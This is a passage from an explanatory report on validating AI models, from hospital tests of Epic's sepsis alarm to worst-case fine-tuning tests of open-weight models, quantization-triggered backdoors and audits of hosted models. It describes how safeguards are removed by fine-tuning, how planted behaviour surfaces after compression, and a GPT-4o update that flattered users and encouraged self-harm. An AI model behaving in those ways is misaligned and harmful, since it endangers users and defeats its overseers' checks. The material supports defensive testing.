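External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place that did not supply its training data. Local validation does this at the site that will use the model. An alarm for sepsis is the best-documented example of why both matter. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and is hard to recognize early.

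Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

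Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. They also evaluated its performance with an alert at any score of 6 or higher.

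| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. In most of the cases it did catch, doctors had already given antibiotics in time. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, identified a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

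### Why the two results differed

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained that Epic had labelled patients by billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh considered this definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the same version elsewhere that used diagnosis codes as labels and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

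The timing of the scores also had a large effect on the results. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. They suspect that the model relied on tests and drugs that doctors ordered because they already thought the patient might have sepsis, much as the skin classifier relied on the ink. The first drop, of 0.25, came from timing alone and is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result.

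According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts, which would increase false alarms. That is a fair point about the 6,128 false alarms, but the AUC does not depend on the threshold. A low threshold should also reduce missed cases, and the model still missed two-thirds of them.

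The mix of patients mattered as well. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for version 1 of the model, but in one of the included studies the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where there was more sepsis and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. A hospital could not have relied on the pooled average either, because the model would be close to useless at an AUC of 0.54 but might be worth having at 0.72.

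### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, and its AUCs were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

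| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm level that catches 60% of cases with a usable score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right at that level | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row multiplies 60% by the share of cases that had a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis cases began before the model could produce a usable score, and an AUC calculated on the remaining patients does not account for them.

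The alarm levels differ even though every site had tuned the model. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's level of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases with a score.

It is unclear how much version 2 still depends on doctors' suspicion of sepsis. When Wong, Currey and colleagues measured it against the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell by only 1 to 3 points. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group around Boston, Dutta and colleagues found no loss in performance when they used only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics. But with scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance held up before clinical recognition therefore seems too strong.

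### Testing at the recipient's site

The recipient can start by comparing its own data with the provider's description of the domain of use, checking each input's range, how often it is missing and how soon it arrives. AESIA expects high-risk systems to detect when they are operating outside their domain. But alarms for unfamiliar inputs, such as those Fraunhofer HHI recommends, can miss a familiar value that has a new meaning. At Mass General Brigham, staff matched each of the model's inputs to a local equivalent and treated a blank oxygen field as "room air". In a hospital where busy nurses leave that field blank, the same rule would record patients on oxygen as breathing room air.

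The next step is to test the system on a local labelled sample. The provider and recipient should agree in advance on what they are counting. For the same patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Someone must also check the labels by hand. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random records, but even if all 35 were correct, the overall error rate could still be as high as 8%.

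Results depend just as much on whether a test counts hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned version 2 on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. Using the highest relevant score from each stay, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences, since a patient can set off many alerts in one stay. But it depends on choices such as the eight-hour window, so a hospital should ask for both.

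Testing by subgroup can show that a system with a good average result performs worse for some groups. At Mass General Brigham, the overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were easy to rank as low risk. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. At Tufts, more than half of the sepsis cases were in patients over 69. Among patients without sepsis, about a third of those over 69 set off an alert, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34.

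### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system processes live data but staff do not see its output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that a silent trial captures the local mix of cases, equipment and workflow, which old training data may not. The trial can also reveal practical faults, such as a score that arrives after the doctor has left the room. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring accuracy as well as delays, missing data and how often the model receives data from patients it does not support.

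Running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, also keeps the alerts from influencing the labels. The Sepsis-3 definition includes orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a visible alert that prompts a doctor to order them can help create the label by which the alert is judged correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, where the alerts were live, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2. They could not test both versions silently because the hospitals already depended on the alarm for patient care. Dutta, Tuttle and colleagues did run version 2 silently.

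There is no standard way to run these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found wide differences in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance for health care. A silent trial also cannot measure how staff will respond to the alerts or whether patients will benefit, so a cautious live trial needs to follow.

The recipient can then use the results to set local alarm levels. At Mass General Brigham, the level that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted from the emergency department. Even at 18, 36% of these emergency admissions would have set off an alert, so a hospital may have to accept more missed cases to keep the workload manageable. It should choose the level using one part of its data and confirm it on another.

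The trial should also include any rule for muting alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, but it can also silence a correct alert that follows a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alert, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

### How many cases a small hospital needs

Consider an invented hospital with 400 encounters a month, of which 3%, or 12, involve sepsis. It expects the alarm to catch 60% of cases and wants to measure this share, called the sensitivity, to within 10 points either way. If s is the expected sensitivity and d the margin of error, the approximate number of sepsis cases needed for a 95% interval is

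n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d² = 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 93

That takes nearly eight months. A margin of 5 points needs 369 cases and about two and a half years. If half the cases are in patients over 69, measuring sensitivity for that group alone to within 10 points takes more than 15 months.

A shorter trial can still show roughly how well the alarm works. After a little over three months, the hospital will have about 40 sepsis cases. If the alarm catches 24 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 45% to 74% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). This is too wide for fine-tuning, but it excludes the 33% that version 1 achieved at Michigan. The hospital can estimate the false alarm rate precisely much sooner, because the same period brings nearly 1,300 patients without sepsis. If 12% of them set off an alert, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

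The hospital could also run the model on old records, provided its software can reconstruct exactly what was in each record at the time. Otherwise, test results that arrived later would affect the scores.

### Estimating performance without labels

Labels can take months to collect, so a recipient may want to estimate performance without them, for example from the model's own confidence. If a dictation system gives its chosen drug names an average probability of 94%, the estimated error rate is 6%. This works only if the system is calibrated at the new site, meaning that names given a 94% probability are right 94% of the time. Calibration may not hold in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues found that two copies of their eye disease model had nearly identical calibration for four familiar types of camera, but clearly different calibration for the fifth. The method does not work with Epic's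 scores, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

Another method adjusts known results to the local mix. Suppose Michigan had borrowed MetroHealth's results for version 2, where the alarm caught 60% of cases and correctly stayed silent for 96% of the other patients. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the Michigan encounters that could be scored, so the predicted share of alerts that are right is

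0.60 × 0.041 / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.04 × 0.959) = 39%

The true share was 13% at the level that caught 60% of cases. The calculation assumes that the model separates patients with and without sepsis equally well at both sites, but it did not. Each site had also tuned its own copy, which may explain part of the difference.

A third method compares the answers of several models. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half the rate at which they disagree. Pairs of the 50 image classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images. The increase was a useful warning that something had changed, but 51% disagreement only shows that the average error was at least 25.5%. The actual average was 74%, far above that minimum, because the models often made the same mistakes.

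All three methods can therefore give reassuring results when performance is poor. They are useful for flagging possible problems or deciding which cases to label first, but a recipient should not accept a system based on their results.

### Sharing the cost of local tests

Wong, Currey and colleagues report that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025. They note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally. An eight-month trial at each hospital would duplicate a lot of work, and the smallest hospitals would find it hardest. A long trial of version 2 would also keep a worse alarm in use at the more than 100 organizations that still had version 1.

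Still, sites differ too much for hospitals to skip local testing altogether. A sensible compromise is for every site to compare its data with the domain of use, run a short silent trial and set its own alarm level, while similar sites share the larger study of accuracy. Mass General Brigham tested nine hospitals in one trial. Its two small "critical access" hospitals had only 102 sepsis cases between them, but that was enough to estimate their AUC at between 0.86 and 0.92. Hospitals outside a group could copy the four-system study, in which each site ran the analysis on its own records and shared only the results.

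The provider should probably pay for the common protocol and software, since it supplies the same model to everyone. It should not choose the sites alone, because it could favour those where the model is likely to do well. Singh has called for more regulatory oversight and more open-source models that hospitals can easily validate and switch off if they do not help.

### What the provider must hand over

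Recipients can do little of this without information that only the provider has.

| Item | What it should contain | Example from the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of use | Intended patients and equipment, required inputs and how soon they must arrive, and the exact definition of what the model predicts | Version 1 learned from billing codes, version 2 from Sepsis-3 |
| Thresholds | Pass limits, a starting alarm level and the data behind both | Epic suggested starting at 25, but catching 60% of cases took levels from 14 to 37 |
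| Test cases | Sample inputs with the correct outputs, and software for scoring local data | Invented patients whose scores a hospital can reproduce |
| Known failures | Groups and conditions in which the system does badly | No reliable score in the first hour without a blood count |

The test cases let a hospital tell a faulty installation from a difference in patients. If its copy gives an invented patient a score of 48 when the provider's documents list 12, something is wrong with the software or the way it reads the inputs. Perhaps a temperature was entered in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. If every score matches and accuracy is still poor, the hospital should check its patients, its labels and how it records data.

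The package should also identify the exact trained model, so that the recipient can tell when a later update replaces the one it tested.

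## Testing models whose weights recipients can change

A hospital that downloads a model's weights can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes. Anyone with a copy, including the hospital, can also retrain the model, compress it or remove its safeguards. A provider that plans to publish weights therefore needs to test both the model it releases and the modified versions that recipients could make.

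*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because it has no way to recall those copies.

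Hosted services often run a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A provider can publish this filter with the weights, but recipients can choose not to run it. Refusals trained into the model are harder to avoid, but recipients can weaken them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

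### What a worst-case test measures

In a worst-case modification test, the provider acts as a hostile recipient would. It tries to make the model as dangerous as possible and measures the result. Let M be the set of changes that a recipient could realistically make, given their skill, data and money, and let R(m) be the model's risk score after change m. The provider wants to know

W = the largest R(m) for any m in M

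The provider can try only some of the changes in M, so the largest score it finds may be lower than W, as with any attack search. M also grows after release, because copies of the weights remain available and people invent better training methods. A careful provider therefore leaves a margin between the highest score it finds and the score it would consider unacceptable.

Tests should also check whether the modified model is still useful to an attacker. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) modified 21 open language models and scored their answers to harmful requests. When the researchers maximized harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded agrees to help but probably gives bad advice. The main results count only modifications after which a model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy.

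### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch.

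The researchers first trained a version that almost never refused requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with web access and another on computer security competitions. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much its release would add to what anyone could already download.

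One of the biology tests shows why the provider has to test a modified version of the model as well as the planned release. The test requires long written answers about biological threats, and experts score about 20%. The gpt-oss model that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version scored higher than the experts.

The retrained version did less well at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and stayed below the expert score of 54%. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

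The security training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed a task in simulated computer networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

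### How far outsiders can check the result

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the three rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss adds beyond them. The fairly small training sets and simple tools bias the results in the opposite direction, and the researchers acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model.

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR had marked six as urgent and considered five of those done. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot check the published scores against them.

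The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. The study did not consider, for example, a biology company that retrains the model heavily for honest reasons and publishes the result. That company would have more money and expertise than the attacker the study imagined, and anyone could download its version.

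### A second test in 2026

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has since reported a second case, Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that it released on 15 July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, internal tests, and early access for four outside organizations. Two of these were FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

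The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for instance because it accepts images and sound and is easy to customize. OpenAI's study did not compare ease of use.

Less evidence has been published, however. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with suppressed refusals but gives no scores for them. It reports that Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a standard test of refusals, while the other open models in its table scored between 98.5% and 99.8%. These scores are for unmodified models, so they are little help in judging what a hostile recipient could do.

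Both companies relied partly on a comparison with models that were already public. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it allows the same drift as comparing each software version only with the one before. Wallace and colleagues warn of this drift and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Most recipients who retrain a model want it to do a job better, but they can weaken its safeguards by accident. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the general models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. The best commercial models scored above 9.

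*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models safer and three others less safe, while in a fifth the effect depended on the model's size. A hospital therefore cannot predict from medical fine-tuning alone whether a model has become safer or less safe.

A small share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data can make a model much less safe. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older chat model, on general instructions. The model's harmful-answer score was 3.1% with clean data, 40.4% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and 51.0% when 20% were. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test was about 48% in all three cases. A company that builds its training set from customer conversations could include a few bad examples without noticing, and an accuracy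 test would not reveal the damage.

Hossain and colleagues found more damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores when a model complied with a harmful request and gave a specific, convincing answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. But they tried up to 40 training settings for each combination of model and data and kept the most harmful result, so this score is closer to what an unlucky recipient would get than what a typical one would. Tan and colleagues' 3.1% is probably nearer to what a careful recipient would get, though it comes from a different model and test.

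A provider can prepare for these recipients by fine-tuning the model on two or three likely jobs and repeating the original tests. For the German dictation model, the obvious job is transcribing Austrian speech. Suppose, with invented figures, that fine-tuning cuts the error on Austrian speech from 12% to 7%, but also cuts the share of very noisy recordings that the model refers to a typist from 95% to 70%. The provider could then warn recipients to reset the referral level after fine-tuning. The company in Graz would still have to test its own version, because its recordings and settings will differ from the provider's.

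### Hostile fine-tuning

The evidence on deliberate attacks is much more consistent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, for each of the 21 models, including five with special defences against modification, at least one modification raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while largely preserving the model's abilities. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the average score after hostile changes was between 0.82 and 0.85. In smaller experiments, a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93, so larger size did not seem to protect them.

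One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but few recipients would want the defended model. Before any attack, it answered only about 18% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, though part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

Defences worked better against a much weaker attack that used little harmful data. One of them, tuned for that attack, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength attack, every score with the tuned defences was at least 0.82. Such a defence may still be useful, because an honest recipient with a few bad training examples is more like the weak attacker than the strong one.

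Researchers often measure a defence's durability in training steps, each of which is one update of the model's weights. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands of harmful examples or more, but in tests by other teams, even the best defences last only several hundred steps.

The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed documents about hazardous biology from the data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous biology, while earlier methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen.

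That figure comes from the team that built the filter, and *TamperBench* tested only safeguards based on refusal. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it, for example in a scientific paper. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering seems to work better for technical knowledge than for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up again from a few examples.

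OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It roughly halved several biology data sets used to train gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as a similar model trained on all of the data, probably because half of a large collection still covers most of the subject.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of the time and money an attack requires. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Providers can make safer decisions by assuming that a determined recipient can remove any refusal, and asking what the model could then do.

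### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

Recipients also have reason to distrust a model file, because its supplier may be hostile. Quantization can damage a model by accident, but an attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once the recipient quantizes it.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Mind the Gap* with three language models and nine versions of the GGUF format. They planted three behaviours and found that the full-precision and compressed models differed by 88.7 percentage points in writing insecure code, 85.0 points in inserting content chosen by the attacker and 30.1 points in refusing harmless requests.

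In 2026, *Widening the Gap* reported high success rates for attacks on AWQ, GPTQ and additional GGUF formats, on which earlier attacks had failed. Some developers had hoped that these more complicated compression methods would be immune to such attacks.

The recipient should therefore test the format it will run. Even a thorough test of the full-precision file could miss all three behaviours. Effects as large as the first two are easy to detect with the right prompts. A handful of programming tasks would almost certainly expose a model that writes insecure code most of the time, but only if the tester thinks to check the code for security faults. A behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase could escape even a very large test.

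Compression can also make a model safer. Tan and colleagues' method for restoring refusals during quantization reduced the 40.4% score in their fine-tuning experiment to 7.9%. In this case, the full-precision result would have overstated the compressed model's risk.

Some recipients cannot run the full-precision version. Inkling comes as a 16-bit file that needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory and a 4-bit file that needs 600 gigabytes. The model card lists one set of benchmark scores but not which file produced them. Recipients who can run only the 4-bit file should repeat the tests that matter to them on that file. Thinking Machines Lab advises recipients to evaluate the model for their own use, language and population, and to add their own filters.

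### Hashes, signatures and component lists

A test result is useful only if the recipient runs the file that was tested. The recipient can check this easily with a cryptographic hash. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. If the hospital's string matches the provider's, the hospital has the same file. It should get the provider's string from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who can replace the file there can also replace the hash.

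A digital signature solves that problem by linking the hash to a signer. The provider signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A bill of materials lists the model's components, such as the base model, the data sets and the software versions.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the provider hashed | Who made the file, and how the model behaves |
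| Signature | Someone with the provider's secret key signed this exact file | Whether a thief used the key, and how the model behaves |
| Component list | What the provider declares to be in the model | Whether the list is true and complete, and how the model behaves |

A supplier who plants hidden behaviour in a model can sign the file, and it will pass every check in the table. The checks are still useful because they let the hospital rely on a colleague's test of the same file and trace a bad file to its source.

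Quantizing a file changes its hash, so the provider's signature no longer applies to the compressed copy. Whoever compresses it should sign the new file and record the hash of the original. If that record is missing, outsiders may still be able to check part of the model's history. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare two models' weights to determine whether they were trained independently. A buyer could use one to check a supplier's claim that it trained a model independently.

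Hashes are already routine. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, displays one for each large file. Signing is newer. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model signing tool in April 2025. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software component lists, now have fields for AI models. It is unclear how many published models have a valid signature or a complete component list, so recipients should ask for both.

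### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders find faults that the provider missed or did not mention. Thinking Machines Lab points out that researchers had to study open weights directly to discover how shallow trained refusals are. Open weights also help with local testing. A hospital can run a silent trial without sending patient records to anyone, and no host can replace the model halfway through.

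Opponents of releasing weights reply that nobody can undo a mistaken release. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own weights, takes this objection seriously. It cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and asks whether society would be safer if everyone had such a model. Defenders could use it to find and repair vulnerabilities, but attackers could exploit them on the many systems not yet repaired.

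Much of the disagreement is about whether outside scrutiny requires public weights. A provider can give selected researchers full access, or let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers, and can withdraw either arrangement if something goes wrong. But the provider then chooses who examines the model and may control what they publish, whereas researchers who download public weights don't need its approval to publish. METR reviewed the gpt-oss study under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had METR remove a comparison with an earlier draft. METR states that its conclusions did not change.

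The two sides also disagree about how much a provider achieves by withholding a model's weights. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the growing popularity of Chinese open models as evidence that safeguards controlled by developers have limits. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another one prevents little harm. This argument fails for a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything available, because releasing it would increase the harm people could do.

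For such a model, the case against release seems stronger. A provider that wrongly withholds a model can publish it a few months later, although the delay hurts the people waiting for it, whereas a wrongly published model stays in circulation. The case against releasing the German dictation model seems very weak. Someone could retrain it to transcribe other people's phone calls, but existing software can already do that, and the clinic in Graz would gain a system that it can test and adapt to its own patients.

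## Checking that a hosted service runs the model that was tested

A clinic that uses a hosted model cannot check the model by hashing its file, because the clinic receives only answers labelled with the model's name. The host (the company that runs the server) may be the model's provider or a separate business that downloaded the weights. In both cases, the name does not cover much of what affects the answers, so a good test result from one server may not apply to another, or to the same server a week later.

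### What a model's name leaves out

Suppose the clinic in Graz also uses a hosted language model to turn doctors' notes into letters. The clinic knows the model's name, its own prompt and the finished letter, but usually little else about how the letter was produced.

| Hidden part | What it controls | How a change could affect the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | How many bits store each weight | The model confuses two similar drug names more often |
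| Serving software | How the server calculates and picks each word | A bug occasionally drops the most likely word |
| Prompt template | The markers between instructions, user's text and reply | The model continues the doctor's note instead of writing a letter |
| Sampling settings | How often the model uses a less likely word | Two runs on the same note give different doses |
| Added instructions and filters | Text that the host inserts, and checks on what goes in and out | A note about an overdose produces a refusal |
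| Routing | Which server answers each request | Letters are good in the morning and bad in the afternoon |

The main sampling setting is the temperature, T. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model gives the right dose a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, the wrong dose appears in 10% of letters at a temperature of 1. It appears in 1.2% at a temperature of 0.5 and in 25% at a temperature of 2.

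Hosts disclose few of these details. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, publicly stated the number format of each model. Together AI served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq did not disclose the precision it used for the same weights. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured open-weight models on many hosts, concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using.

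### Comparing two sets of answers

If the weights are public, a tester can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the host's. The comparison has to allow for some variation, because exact matching does not work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several hosts with random sampling switched off, and the answers never matched their own copy's exactly. They attribute this to differences in software and to calculations that vary from run to run.

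*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. The tester picks a set of prompts, 25 in most of the experiments, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from the host and ten from the reference copy, using the same settings. The tester needs repeated answers because a model that picks words at random will give different answers even when nothing is wrong.

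The tester then needs a kernel, a function that measures how alike two answers are. The one that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same character. The tester applies it only to answers to the same prompt and calculates

distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

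If both sets come from the same model, an answer from one set should resemble the other set as much as its own, and the distance should be close to zero.

This invented example uses one prompt, "The patient should take the tablet", and four answers from each source. The kernel counts matching words instead of characters to keep the arithmetic short.

| Reference copy | Host |
|---|---|
| once a day | twice every day |
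| once a day | twice every morning |
| once every day | once every morning |
| twice a day | twice every morning |

"Once a day" and "twice a day" match in two positions, so their similarity is 2. The six pairs within the reference answers have an average similarity of 2, and so do the six pairs within the host's answers. The 16 pairs that combine one answer from each side have a total similarity of 14, or 0.875 on average. The distance is therefore

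2 + 2 − 2 × 0.875 = 2.25

To find out whether 2.25 is unusually large, the tester pools the eight answers, divides them into two groups of four in each of the 70 possible ways, and recalculates the distance each time. If both sources were the same model, the real division would be no more likely than any other to give a large distance. Only the real division and the same division with its groups swapped give a distance of 2.25 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the tester concludes that the host's answers differ from the reference. With hundreds of answers, there are too many divisions to try, so the software uses a random sample of them.

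### Eleven of 31 services in summer 2024

Gao and colleagues tried their test on five models they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions, a difference that hardly matters to most customers.

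Cai and colleagues later got less favourable results with the same kernel. On quantized versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the test detected the quantization less than 20% of the time. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a host has not quantized a small model.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the published weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Perplexity ran four of the 11, Amazon Bedrock three, Groq two, and Fireworks and Replicate one each. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and state that no host saw the research before publication.

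These results are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to choosing a host, but they show that an outsider can do such an audit cheaply. Testing the most expensive service with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

The size of the distance is also informative. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The sample answers suggest that Perplexity's version varied its wording less than the original. A lower temperature than the one requested could explain this, but an outsider can't confirm it from the text alone.

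### One answer per question

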